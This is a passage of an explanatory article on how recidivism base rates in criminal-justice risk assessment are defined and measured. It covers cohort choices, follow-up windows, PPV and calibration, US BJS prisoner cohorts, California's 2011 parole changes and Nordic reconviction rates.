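# Base rates in criminal-justice risk prediction: how they are measured and why they are hard to compare

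## What a base rate is and how a cohort produces one

Risk assessment tools in criminal justice are questionnaires, scoring sheets and computer models that estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Judges use them to decide whom to release before trial and what sentence to impose, and probation officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of such tools in use worldwide at more than 200. Developers build a tool from the records of people who went through the justice system some years earlier, and one of the first things they need from those records is the base rate, the share of people who came back. Two agencies can follow very similar people and still publish very different base rates, because each agency decides whom to follow, for how long, and what counts as coming back.

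A base rate is the proportion of people in a defined group who have a defined outcome within a defined time. Everyone in the group has already had some contact with the justice system. The outcome is called recidivism, which means a recorded return to that system through re-arrest, reconviction or return to prison. If 1,000 people leave prison and police arrest 450 of them within two years, the two-year re-arrest base rate is 45%. Someone arrested six times in those two years counts only once.

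*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (Russell, 2020) limits the term "base rate" to people who have already been referred, arrested, tried or sentenced. The rate estimates how many of them will return, so a first arrest at the age of forty never enters the numerator, however common such arrests may be. It usually covers only one or two years. A lifetime rate, the share of people who have the outcome at any point before they die, can only be higher for the same group and outcome.

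Crime rates and base rates have different numerators and denominators. A city's crime rate is the number of recorded incidents, or of arrests, per 100,000 residents in a year. Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues (2024), in *The Criminal Justice Base Rate Project*, point out that several people can take part in one incident and that one person can be responsible for many. A man who commits ten burglaries after leaving prison may add ten to the numerator of the crime rate but adds only one to that of the base rate. The denominator of a crime rate is everyone who lives in the city, while that of a base rate is whatever group an agency has chosen to follow. Hamilton and colleagues also calculate base rates for the general population, but these serve a different purpose. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If police stop arresting people for minor first offences, arrests per 100,000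 residents fall, while the people who still enter the system have longer records and probably a higher base rate.

### The choices that fix the rate

Researchers obtain a base rate by following a cohort, a group of people who share an entry event within a set period. The entry event, or index event, may be an arrest, a conviction, a screening interview or a release from prison. Follow-up usually starts at this event. In an imaginary state, prisons release 1,000 people in one calendar year. Police arrest 450 of them within two years for something they did after release, so the state's analyst records a base rate of 45%. The analyst made several decisions to get that figure and could have defended a different choice for each.

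The rate depends on whom the analyst includes in the cohort. If the analyst had added 1,000 people who began probation that year, and police had later arrested 250 of them, the rate would have been 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. The rate also depends on whether the analyst counts releases or people. If a prison each year releases 10 new people who never return and the same 10 people who always do, every annual cohort has a return rate of 50%. But over ten years, only 10 of the 110 people released, or 9%, return. Statisticians call the annual cohort an event-based sample, because it counts releases, and the list of 110 a person-based sample. *The Limits of Recidivism* (National Academies, 2022) reproduces figures from 17 US states in which an average of 39% of an event-based sample returned to prison within three years, against 23% of a person-based one. Both figures are valid, but the first describes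 the people released in a given year, and the second describes everyone who has been in prison over a period.

The analyst also has to decide who stays in the denominator. The Wisconsin Department of Justice advises removing people who can no longer reoffend before follow-up ends, such as those who die, move out of the state or spend the whole period in custody. If 40 members of the imaginary cohort die or move away in the second year without a new arrest, removing them raises the base rate from 45% (450 out of 1,000) to 47% (450 out of 960).

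The starting point of the count matters more. US states that measured juvenile reoffending in 2009 used different starting points, according to Youth Today's *National Standard Coming for Juvenile Recidivism Rates?* (2009). Some counted young people who were still on parole, and others began only when parole was over. Suppose parole in the imaginary state lasts one year and an arrest ends it. Police arrest 320 people in that year, and the other 680 finish parole. Over the next two years police arrest 200 of the 680. An agency that starts counting at the end of parole reports a rate of 29%, which leaves out the year with the most arrests.

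A related problem is time at risk, the part of follow-up that a person spends free. The Council of Juvenile Correctional Administrators (CJCA), an association of the officials who run state juvenile agencies, addressed it in a 2009 white paper, *Defining and Measuring Recidivism*, which Michigan's health department (MDHHS) attached to its *Adjudicated Youth Recidivism Rates* (2017). If an agency locks someone up again after two months and holds them for six, those six months should not count as follow-up, because the person had little opportunity to offend in the community.

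The length of the window has the most predictable effect. A longer window can only raise the rate or leave it level, because a person who enters the numerator stays there. In the imaginary cohort, the rate is 32% at one year, 45% at two and 52% at three, with each year adding less than the one before. The National Academies calls three years an implicit standard in some circles, a compromise between waiting for the rate to level off and publishing while the result is still useful. But in the CJCA paper's survey of 40 state juvenile agencies, 60% used a one-year window, 37.5% a two-year window and 37.5% a three-year window, and many agencies used more than one.

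A base rate also depends on which event is counted. Some arrests lead to no charge, some charges lead to no conviction, and many convictions lead to no prison sentence, so each later stage gives a lower rate for the same people. Robertson et al., in *Recidivism Among Justice-Involved Youth*, cite Virginia's figures for juveniles on probation in 2015. Within 12 months, police had re-arrested 34.1% of them and courts had found 23.3% responsible for a new offence. Arrest counts include people who did nothing wrong, while conviction counts miss people who committed an offence but avoided a guilty verdict. All of these measures reflect both what a person did and how officials responded. The National Academies notes that when two people commit the same crime, the one who lives under heavier policing may be the only one arrested.

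Convictions also take time, so an analyst who counts them on the last day of the window misses everyone whose case is still in court. In the imaginary cohort, courts eventually convict 200 people for offences from the first year after release, but only 120 of them have been convicted by the first anniversary. The rate is 12% if the analyst counts then and 20% if the analyst waits for the remaining convictions. The extra waiting time is called the finalisation period.

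Finally, the new event has to be independent of the one that put the person in the cohort. Police arrest 480 members of the imaginary cohort within two years, but 30 of them are arrested only for something older, such as a burglary from before the prison sentence that detectives have just solved. An analyst who counts every arrest reports 48% instead of 45%. A conviction after release for an offence from before the index conviction is a pseudo-reconviction, an important term in British statistics. Technical violations, which are breaches of supervision conditions such as missed appointments, raise a similar difficulty because only someone already under supervision can commit one. Some technical violations are also recorded in place of new crimes, and the National Academies warns that it is often impossible to tell these from other technical violations in prison admission data.

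The table lists the rates for the imaginary cohort and adds one more outcome, arrest for a violent felony. Unless otherwise noted, each rate counts only offences committed after release, measures time from release and includes all 1,000 people in the denominator.

| Rule | Numerator | Denominator | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Arrest within two years, with people starting probation added | 700 | 2,000 | 35% |
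| Arrest within two years, without those who died or moved away | 450 | 960 | 47% |
| Arrest within two years of the end of parole | 200 | 680 | 29% |
| Arrest within one year | 320 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Arrest within three years | 520 | 1,000 | 52% |
| Conviction for an offence in the first year | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Any arrest on file within two years, old matters included | 480 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Arrest for a violent felony within two years | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

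Except for the row that adds people on probation, every row in the table covers the same releases, and people's behavior is the same in each.

### The absence of common rules

Russell, whose main subject is how errors differ between racial groups, also notes that there are no standards for three of these choices: how long to follow people, which outcome to track, and which events are part of the index event rather than independent of it. He concludes that base rates are difficult to compare between models, between jurisdictions or over time.

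Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies, which test an existing tool on a group of people. The outcomes in those studies ranged from any arrest to reimprisonment, and the follow-up ranged from six months to an average of more than eleven years. Tool developers also use different outcomes and follow-up periods. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Ohio Risk Assessment System is based on a one-year re-arrest rate of 38%, while STRONG-R, a tool for people on probation and parole in Washington State, is based on a two-year rate of new charges of 25%. The Ohio rate is higher despite the shorter follow-up, but this doesn't show that people in Ohio reoffend more, because the two rates also measure different outcomes in different populations.

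Several bodies have tried to write common rules. In 1997 Washington's legislature asked its research institute for a shared definition, and Barnoski (1997), in *Standards for Improving Research Effectiveness in Adult and Juvenile Justice*, answered most of the questions above. Under his rules, follow-up starts on release to the community, and an offence counts if it was committed within the follow-up window. The window should be long enough to capture 75 to 80% of reoffending, which he put at a minimum of 24 months for adults and 18 for juveniles, with 12 more months for the courts to finish. Arrests are reported separately. Agencies could depart from the rules if they explained why. The CJCA white paper followed in 2009 with 15 standards, and it starts measurement at the date of disposition, the juvenile court's equivalent of sentencing, rather than at release. Eight years later Michigan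 was still drafting a statewide definition for juveniles, and MDHHS reported that it had no money for the database needed to produce the numbers.

One argument against a single standard is that researchers can learn more by measuring several outcomes. The National Academies describes a study by Harding and colleagues, who found that imprisonment affected later reimprisonment but not later reconviction. They could trace the difference to technical violations only because they had measured both outcomes. Treatment programmes, parole boards and prison planners also use rates for different purposes. The same report suggests a more modest remedy, in which researchers explain their choice of follow-up window and keep the date of every event so that others can calculate the rate for another length of time. This would address differences in the window, but it would not help a reader who has only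 arrests from one state and only convictions from another.

Technical choices also affect individuals' scores. Greene and colleagues call it predictive inconsistency when one person receives different scores because developers made different, equally defensible decisions. Their example is *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 Iowa case in which one tool classed the defendant as high risk of sexual reoffending and another as average risk. The tools used different outcome data, and one sorts people into three categories while the other uses five.

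### How the base rate changes what a score means

A tool turns a person's record into a score, and someone then has to decide which scores count as high risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, asks whether a 45% or a 20% chance of reoffending should count as a positive prediction. A lower threshold flags more people who will reoffend, but also more who will not. Russell stresses that no calculation can find the right trade-off, because it depends on which error is worse. Wrongly flagging someone can lead to needless detention, and missing someone who will reoffend can lead to harm to others.

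Once there is a threshold, three numbers describe how the flag performs. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged, and the false negative rate is the remainder, 1 − *s*. The false positive rate, *q*, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged. An analyst can calculate *s* and *q* only after finding out who reoffended. A judge sees the flag without knowing the outcome, so the relevant number is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

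The base rate, *p*, connects them. In a cohort of *N* people, *p·N* have the outcome and the tool flags *s·p·N* of these correctly. The other (1 − *p*)·*N* do not have it, and the tool flags *q*·(1 − *p*)·*N* of them by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes *N* and leaves the formula from which Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, begins his analysis of pretrial tools:

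PPV = *s·p* / (*s·p* + *q*·(1 − *p*))

Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will have the outcome and 30% of those who will not (*s* = 0.6, *q* = 0.3). The next table shows the results for 1,000 people at three base rates from the imaginary cohort: 45% for any new arrest within two years, 20% for a conviction from the first year, and 5% for a violent felony arrest.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | All flags | PPV |
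|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 270 of 450 | 165 of 550 | 435 | 62% |
| 20% | 120 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 360 | 33% |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 315 | 10% |

Odds make the pattern easier to see. The tool is twice as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not, and this ratio, *s/q*, is its likelihood ratio. A flag therefore doubles the odds at any base rate, but the resulting probability is lower when the outcome is rarer. At a base rate of 20%, the odds go from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, or one chance in three. At 5%, they go from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, or just under one chance in ten.

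The false positive rate is 30% in every row, but the share of flags that are wrong rises from 38% to 90% as the base rate falls. People call both quantities "false positives", which causes much confusion. Russell's statement that lower base rates might lead to more false positives fits the number of mistaken flags, which rises here from 165 to 285, but not the false positive rate *q*, which stays the same. One tool can therefore produce different errors for groups with different base rates, including racial groups.

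Most validation studies report neither quantity. They report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that every reoffender outscored every non-reoffender. Since each comparison takes one person from each group, the relative size of the groups does not affect the AUC. If every non-reoffender's record were copied ten times, the AUC would stay the same, while the base rate and the PPV would both drop. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (Martínez-Garay, 2023) gives the example of two tools that both have an AUC of 0.75. In one, 15% of the high-risk group reoffend, and in the other 50% do, which is a large difference for a judge who wants to match a sentence to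 a risk.

The AUC need not change with the base rate, but it can. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, warns against treating sensitivity and specificity (1 − *q*, the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly) as fixed properties of a tool. In a reasonably accurate tool, sensitivity tends to rise with the base rate while specificity tends to fall, though no exact rule links them. In practice, a base rate changes because the people or the outcome changed, and a tool may be better at identifying future shoplifters than future robbers. The worked example holds *s* and *q* constant to isolate the effect of *p*. In a real cohort, switching the outcome from any arrest to violent arrest would change all three, and the formula would need the new values.

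Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is a separate property, and it suffers directly when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer fits the same tool to the outcome with a 45% base rate, so that it assigns a 62% risk to the people it flags and 32% to everyone else. Used unchanged where the base rate is 20%, it predicts about 427 reoffenders among 1,000 people when there are 200. The ratio of expected to observed cases, a common measure of calibration, is 2.1, where 1 would be perfect. The tool still ranks people as well as before. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies, points out that a tool can distinguish well between people while overestimating the risk of all of them. The same kind of overestimate would appear if an evaluator checked a tool built on re-arrests against reconvictions, even if the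 people were the same.

Of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, only two reported calibration, and in the forensic psychiatric review 41 of the 50 studies reported only the AUC. Readers cannot work out the PPV from the AUC alone, because the PPV also depends on the base rate. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of about 0.70 has a PPV of roughly 70% when the base rate is 50%, 25% when it is 10%, and 10% when it is 3%.

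## Released prisoners in the United States: one cohort, many rates

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical agency of the US Department of Justice, has studied real cohorts like the imaginary one. It has followed samples of people who left state prisons in 1983, 1994, 2005, 2008 and 2012, and researchers and journalists cite the results widely. For the 2012 cohort alone, the published rates run from 20% to 71%, depending on the outcome and the follow-up window. The rates of return to prison would be lower still if they counted people instead of releases.

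### How BJS builds a cohort

State corrections departments send prisoner records to the National Corrections Reporting Program (NCRP), which BJS runs. People who leave prison after a sentence of at least one year are eligible for the cohort. BJS draws a random sample in each participating state and weights it to represent everyone eligible who left prison there that year. In the 2012 study, according to the National Academies, a sample of 92,100 people represented 408,300. The cohorts leave out federal prisoners, whom the US Sentencing Commission follows separately.

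Fingerprint-based identification numbers connect each prison record to the person's "rap sheet", the history of arrests and prosecutions that police and judges also use. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) collects rap sheets from the states and from the FBI, whose Interstate Identification Index covers arrests elsewhere in the country. The BJS report *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) found that 11% of the cohort had an arrest outside the releasing state within five years. An agency that searches only its own state's records misses those arrests, but its base rate falls by less than 11 points because some of the same people also had an arrest in the releasing state.

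States keep rap sheets in different ways, and BJS tries to correct for this. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, Durose, Cooper and Snyder removed arrests that not all states record, such as those for many traffic offences, and warrants that states had logged as arrests. They also tried to remove people who had died. The 1994 study had relied on deaths noted in rap sheets, but Durose and colleagues added a death file from the Social Security Administration and found that 1,595 of the 70,878 people sampled had died within five years. The FBI's records included fewer than a tenth of those deaths. Without the extra file, the five-year arrest rate would have been about half a percentage point lower.

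The rates for the 2005 cohort changed again when BJS extended the study to nine years. For *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism*, Alper, Durose and Markman (2018) collected the rap sheets a second time and excluded people who had died since the first study, which removed 3,350 people from the population the sample represents. The three-year arrest rate for the same releases rose from 67.8% to 68.4%. Alper and colleagues attribute such differences to the deaths, but the deaths could explain the whole rise only if police had arrested almost none of the 3,350 people in their first three years out, which is unlikely. The second collection probably also found arrests that were missing from the first.

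According to *Recidivism of State Prisoners*, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), states entered the 2012 study if they could supply prison records and FBI or state identification numbers. BJS does not choose states to represent the country. Eleven states took part in the 1983 study, 15 in 1994, 30 in 2005, 24 in 2008 and 34 in 2012. The 34 states accounted for 79% of state prison releases in 2012, but the rates describe only those states, and no national rate exists.

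The 2012 cohort is still the latest. Newer figures come only from state agencies, which use their own definitions and publish on their own schedules. CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal*, a compilation of state figures, lists 11 states that have published nothing on people released after 2019. In Hawaii, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, the most recent figures are for people released in 2016.

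### Nine rates from one year of releases

The next table shows cumulative figures for the 2012 cohort by outcome and window, as the National Academies reproduces them from the BJS report.

| Outcome | States with data | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 34 | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| Conviction | 31 | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Return to prison | 21 | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

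The highest rate is more than three and a half times the lowest. All nine describe people who left prison in the same year, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the recidivism rate". But the rows do not cover quite the same people. Three of the 34 states lacked usable conviction data. The count for returns to prison comes from the report's introduction, which LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021) reprints. Part of the gap between rows may therefore reflect differences between states.

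The ratio of people with a conviction to people with an arrest rises with follow-up time, so an evaluator cannot use a fixed conversion factor to check an arrest-based tool against convictions. For every 100 people with an arrest, the table shows 62 with a conviction after one year, 73 after three years and 77 after five. Applying the one-year ratio to the five-year arrest rate would give a conviction rate of 44% for the cohort, but the actual rate is 54%. The ratio probably rises because courts need time to deal with arrests, and because people arrested several times have more chances of being convicted at least once.

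A technical violation can send someone back to prison without a new conviction, so the return-to-prison rate can be higher or lower than the conviction rate. Among people aged 65 or older at release, 13.0% had a new conviction within five years and 14.4% had returned to prison. For most other groups, the conviction rate is higher.

The choice of cell also changes what a score means. If the tool in the earlier example kept its likelihood ratio of 2 for all nine outcomes, a generous assumption, 83% of flagged people would have an arrest within five years, but only 33% would return to prison within one. The same flag could therefore be used to say that a person will very probably reoffend or that they will probably stay out of prison.

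Which group has the higher base rate also depends on the length of follow-up. Within one year, police had arrested 38.9% of Hispanic people in the cohort and 35.1% of white people. By three years the rates were nearly equal, at 59.4% and 59.8%. By five years the white rate was higher, at 69.5% against 66.9%. Because errors depend on base rates, an evaluator testing whether a tool treats the two groups alike would start from a higher Hispanic rate with a one-year window and a higher white rate with a five-year window.

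Which offence group looks safer also depends on which arrests are counted. Within five years, 65.2% of people who had been in prison for a violent offence were arrested for any type of offence, compared with 78.3% of those who had been in prison for a property offence. But if only arrests for violence count, the violent-offence group has the higher rate, at 32.4% compared with 29.6%. For the whole cohort, the five-year rate of arrest for a violent offence is 28.3%, well under half the rate for any arrest.

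The overall figure is high mainly because of public order offences, for which 54.1% of the cohort were arrested. The largest part of this category is a mixture of minor crimes, failures to appear in court, and violations of probation or parole. Some of the arrests that BJS counts as "arrest for a new crime" are therefore for technical violations, which are hard to remove because local recording practices differ. Durose and colleagues report that when a person on parole is arrested for burglary, some police agencies record a burglary, some a parole violation and some both. The rap sheet does not show which practice the agency follows.

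### What happens in a longer window

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) followed the 2008 cohort for ten years, longer than any other. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021), the cumulative share with at least one arrest rises from 66% after three years to 82% after ten, while the share arrested in a given year falls from 43% in the first year to 22% in the tenth. Both measures use the same arrests, but a reader who sees only the cumulative share may conclude that nearly everyone goes on offending, and one who sees only the annual share may conclude that people gradually stop.

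Alper and colleagues define three rates for the 2005 cohort. The cumulative percentage counts everyone arrested at least once since release. The annual arrest percentage counts everyone arrested in a particular year, whether or not they had been arrested before. The annual percentage of first arrests counts only people whose first arrest since release fell in that year, so these percentages add up over the years to the cumulative percentage. All three use the whole cohort as the denominator. A fourth rate, shown in the last column below, can be calculated from their figures by dividing the first arrests in a year by the number of people who had not been arrested between release and the start of that year.

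| Year after release (2005 cohort) | Any arrest in that year | First arrest since release | At least one arrest so far | First arrest, among people with none before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 44% |
| 3 | 34% | 8.3% | 68.4% | 21% |
| 9 | 24% | 1.0% | 83.4% | 6% |

Police arrested about a quarter of the cohort in the ninth year, but only 1% of the cohort was arrested for the first time since release that year. The cumulative curve flattens because few people are left to add to it, and it doesn't count further arrests of people already included. Over nine years the cohort had an estimated 1,994,000 arrests, about five per person, and 60% of them came after the third year. A three-year study would have captured 82% of the people arrested within nine years, but only 40% of the arrests.

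The last column is the most useful one for reassessing someone already in the community. The chance of an arrest in the next year is 44% on the day of release, 21% after two years without an arrest, and 6% after eight. An agency that kept applying the first-year rate to everyone under supervision would greatly overestimate the risk for people who had gone years without an arrest. Even so, 47% of people with no arrest in the first three years were arrested in the following six.

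### Whether the rates are falling

The published three-year arrest rate was 68% for the 2005 cohort, 66% for the 2008 cohort and 62% for the 2012 cohort. The Bureau of Justice Statistics warns against comparing the 2012 figure directly with the earlier ones, because the set of states and the makeup of the prison population have changed. Several things other than the people themselves could explain the decline, and some of them can be checked.

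Differences between cohorts can distort comparisons of their arrest rates. In an earlier comparison, Durose and colleagues looked at the 1994 and 2005 cohorts in the 12 states that took part in both studies, and found that the three-year arrest rate rose from 66.9% to 69.3%. But the later cohort was older, with 32.1% aged 40 or over compared with 17.2% in the earlier one, and older people have fewer arrests. Durose and colleagues then standardised the 2005 rate by calculating what it would have been if that cohort had had the same mix of ages, sexes, races and offences as the 1994 one. The standardised rate was 71.6%, which nearly doubled the increase.

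Durose and colleagues then repeated the test with violent arrests only, and the increase disappeared. The rate was 21.3% for 1994 and 21.8% for 2005, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suspected that the increase came from more complete records. Between the two studies, states had moved paper files onto computers with the help of more than $500 million in federal grants, and police had begun to report more minor offences. Arrests for violence had probably been recorded in both periods, while many petty arrests from the 1990s had not. Since nobody could measure the effect, they advised against comparing the 2005 rates with those in earlier reports.

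The later decline is better supported. Nineteen states took part in the 2005, 2008 and 2012 studies, and LexBlog reproduces the comparison for those states alone. Within five years, police had arrested 77% of the people released in 2005, 75% of those released in 2008 and 71% of those released in 2012. The 2005 and 2012 figures are within a percentage point of the rates for all participating states, so changes in which states took part explain very little of the decline.

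The mix of prisoners did change. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Changing State of Recidivism* (2018) found that in 23 states, the share of people aged 55 or over at release rose from 3.2% in 2005 to 5.8% in 2012, while the share with a drug offence fell from 30.9% to 26.6%. The BJS figures can be used to estimate how much an older cohort would affect the recidivism rate.

| Age at release | Share of 2005 cohort | Share of 2012 cohort | Five-year arrest rate, 2005 | Five-year arrest rate, 2012 |
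|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or younger | 17.7% | 16.2% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 39 | 51.1% | 49.9% | 78.6% | 74.4% |
| 40 or older | 31.2% | 33.9% | 69.2% | 61% |

Changes in who left prison account for only a small part of the fall in the five-year arrest rate, from 76.6% for people released in 2005 to 70.8% for those released in 2012. If each age group had kept its 2005 rate and only the age mix had changed, the overall rate would have been 76.3%. The same calculation by the offence people were imprisoned for gives 76.2%. Criminal history is a stronger predictor than either. Among the 2005 releases, 86.5% of people with ten or more earlier arrests were arrested again within five years, against 60.8% of people with four or fewer. But the share with ten or more earlier arrests was 43% in 2005 and, as Courthouse News reported from the later study, about 43% in 2012. The arrest rate fell within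 every age group and every offence group.

Police arrested a smaller share of the people released in 2012 than of those released in 2005, but the later group did not necessarily commit fewer crimes. Arrests also depend on what victims report and where officers patrol, and changes in record-keeping could have raised or lowered the measured rate. The five-year rate of arrest for violence barely changed, at 28.6% for the 2005 cohort and 28.3% for the 2012 cohort, although the two cohorts cover slightly different states. A tool built on the 2005 cohort to predict any arrest would have overestimated risk in the 2012 cohort, while one built to predict violent arrest would have needed almost no adjustment.

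### Counting releases and counting people

Each BJS cohort is an event-based sample, so people who repeatedly return to prison are overrepresented in it compared with all former prisoners. Rhodes (2014), in *American prisons are not a revolving door*, compares this to asking shoppers in a mall how often they visit. Daily visitors are the most likely to be interviewed, so the average answer will be too high for shoppers in general.

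Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2014), in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison*, measured the size of the effect. They used NCRP records of admissions and releases in 17 states from 2000 to 2012 and calculated returns to prison in both ways. The National Academies gives these averages:

| Returned to prison | Event-based sample | Person-based sample |
|---|---|---|
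| Within one year | 21% | 12% |
| Within three years | 39% | 23% |
| Within five years | 46% | 27% |
| Never, in up to twelve years | 51% | 68% |

The event-based five-year rate of 46% matches the event-based rate that BJS later published for the 2012 cohort. Among people counted once each, 27% had returned within five years. Of the whole person-based sample, 20% returned once and 11% returned more than once.

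A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose 100 people pass through a prison system over a decade. Seventy leave prison once and never return. The other 30 leave three times each, returning after their first and second releases but not their third. That makes 70 + 90 = 160 releases, of which 60 (37.5%) are followed by a return, although only 30 of the 100 people (30%) ever return.

If the 30 people leave prison five times each instead of three, there are 220 releases, and 120 of them are followed by a return. The rate by release rises to 55%, while the rate by person stays at 30%, because the same people are returning more often. Each extra return to prison and release adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the rate by release.

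A parole board that wants to know how many of the people leaving prison this year will return needs the event-based rate, because frequent returners make up a large part of this year's releases. BJS publishes its rates for that group and describes them that way, but others have applied them to different groups. The National Academies gives two examples. Healthy People 2020, a federal public health programme, used figures from prison releases to describe people leaving jails as well, and a *Harvard Political Review* article applied them to all former prisoners. The person-based rate is the relevant one for the claim that most people who go to prison will return, and it does not support that claim.

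The person-based figures cover only 17 states, omit returns before 2000, and count only returns to prison. The BJS arrest rates also come from event-based samples, so the share of all former prisoners with a new arrest is probably lower than 71%, but the study by Rhodes and colleagues does not show how much lower.

The two kinds of sample lead to different risk predictions for the same person. People who often return to prison appear several times in a sample of releases, and the average risk predicted by a tool trained on that sample will match the average release. If a court then uses the tool on people facing prison for the first time, few of whom will return often, its predictions will probably be too high unless it takes full account of criminal history.

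### What a return to prison consists of

Rhodes adds that most people who return to prison once seem to do so for technical violations, not new crimes, though he calls the data "not definitive". If he is right, a base rate built on returns to prison mostly measures how strictly parole officers enforce rules. But the National Academies describes two other studies suggesting that many violations labeled technical involve alleged crimes.

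Grattet, Petersilia and Lin (2008) examined more than 265,000 violations that California recorded as technical in 2003 and 2004. In 35% of them, the person had broken only a condition of supervision, for example by failing to report or by moving without telling anyone. The other 65% involved conduct that allegedly broke state criminal law. About a tenth of these, or roughly 17,000 cases, concerned alleged serious crimes such as robbery, rape and first-degree burglary, but were still recorded as technical violations.

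Pfaff (2015) used a 2004 survey in which BJS interviewed people in state prisons. Of those in prison on a technical violation, 68.3% said that the return had followed an arrest for a new crime. The figure is close to the Californian one, but it describes the people in prison on a particular day (the stock) rather than those who enter over a year (the flow). The two can differ widely. Suppose a prison admits 100 people a year for missed appointments, who stay three months, and 100 for new crimes, who stay nine. On any given day it holds about 25 of the first group and 75 of the second, so new crimes make up 75% of the stock but 50% of the flow. Pfaff's estimate may be too high for this reason. The Californian study avoids this problem because it counted violations as they occurred, but it covers one state and relies on allegations that no court had tested.

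Together the two studies weaken Rhodes's reading. He used prison admission data, which often do not show whether a violation involved a new crime. The share of returns that involve no new crime is uncertain and probably varies widely from state to state. Neither including nor excluding technical violations gives an accurate rate of new crime. In California, excluding them from the numerator would have left out the 65% of violations that involved alleged crimes, and including them would have counted the 35% that did not.

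### California after 2011

California also shows how a base rate can change when the law changes where people go after a violation. For years the state had sent large numbers of people on parole back to its prisons, and Rhodes found that its return rate was the highest of the 17 states in the data from 2000 to 2012. In 2011 the US Supreme Court, in *Brown v. Plata*, required California to reduce its prison population. Under a law that took effect that October, most people who violated parole served their time in county jails instead, so they were not counted as having returned to prison.

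The change reached the release cohorts gradually, because each cohort has a three-year window and the new rule began partway through several of them.

| Date of release | Months of the three-year window under the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2008 | 0 of 36 |
| 1 July 2009 | 9 of 36 |
| 1 July 2010 | 21 of 36 |
| 1 July 2011 | 33 of 36 |
| 1 July 2012 | 36 of 36 |

Since most returns happen early, the first months of the window affect the return rate more than the last. A person released in July 2010 spent the first 15 months under the old rule, while a person released in July 2011 spent only three months under it. So although the law changed on a single day, the largest break in the return rate should fall between the 2010 and 2011 cohorts.

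The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation changed its main measure at this point, replacing the three-year return-to-prison rate with the three-year conviction rate, starting with people released between July 2011 and June 2012 (CDCR, 2017). The department called the new measure more meaningful, and the measure also matched the definition of recidivism that the state had adopted. The switch makes sense, since the return-to-prison rate no longer measured the same thing after 2011. But a reader who compares the department's headline rates across the switch will be comparing returns to prison for one group with convictions for the next.

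As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people leave California's prisons under the old rule. Within three years, 600 are back in state prison, 200 with a new sentence and 400 for parole violations alone. Courts convict 450 of the 1,000 of a new crime, including some sentenced only to a short jail stay or probation. The return rate is 60% and the conviction rate is 45%. If everyone behaves the same way under the new rule, the 400 go to county jail instead, and the return rate falls to 20%. The conviction and arrest rates do not change.

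In practice, the conviction rate may not stay constant. Under the old rule, a prosecutor who heard that a person on parole had committed a burglary could leave the matter to the parole authorities, who would send the person back to prison without a trial. Once that route led only to a short stay in jail, the prosecutor had more reason to bring charges. If this led to convictions for 50 people in the example who would otherwise have had none, the conviction rate would rise from 45% to 50%. Behaviour would then appear much better by the return rate and slightly worse by the conviction rate, though it had not changed.

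A risk tool built on the earlier returns would predict 600 returns where there are now 200. To correct its predictions, the developer would need data from after the change, which would take another three years to collect.

Returns to prison also fell nationally between the 2005 and 2012 cohorts, and by more than arrests did. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy research organisation, reports that 30.4% of the 2005 cohort and 19.9% of the 2012 cohort were back in prison within a year, a fall of about a third. The one-year arrest rate fell by 15%, from 43.4% to 36.8%. The BJS return figures come from slightly different states in the two studies, but Pew compared the same 23 states and found a similar decline in returns within three years, from 48% to 37%. Fewer arrests can explain some of the decline, and the rest probably reflects decisions by parole officers, courts and legislatures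 about when to send someone back to prison.

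## Reconviction in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and other countries

Rules for counting recidivism differ even more between countries than between US states. The best-known international figure is from Norway, where 20% of the people who left prison in 2005 had a new conviction within two years. Commentators often compare it with British rates. The Adam Smith Institute's *Methods that might reduce recidivism*, for example, gives about 20% for Norway, 37.1% for people leaving custody in England and Wales and 42.8% for Scotland, although it adds that there are important caveats. Both British rates cover only one year, so the gap at first seems even wider than these figures suggest.

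The Norwegian rate comes from *Retur* (Graunbøl, Kielstrup et al., 2010), which applied a single definition of recidivism to five Nordic countries. A person counts as a recidivist only if, within two years of release, they commit a new offence and receive a final conviction for it. The correctional service must also carry out the sentence, which means prison or some form of supervision in the community. Fines, waived prosecutions and suspended sentences without supervision don't count, partly because most of the prison services' registers don't record them. Someone who leaves a Norwegian prison, steals from a shop a month later and pays a fine is therefore counted among the 80% with no reconviction.

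### Norwegian rates from 9% to 53%

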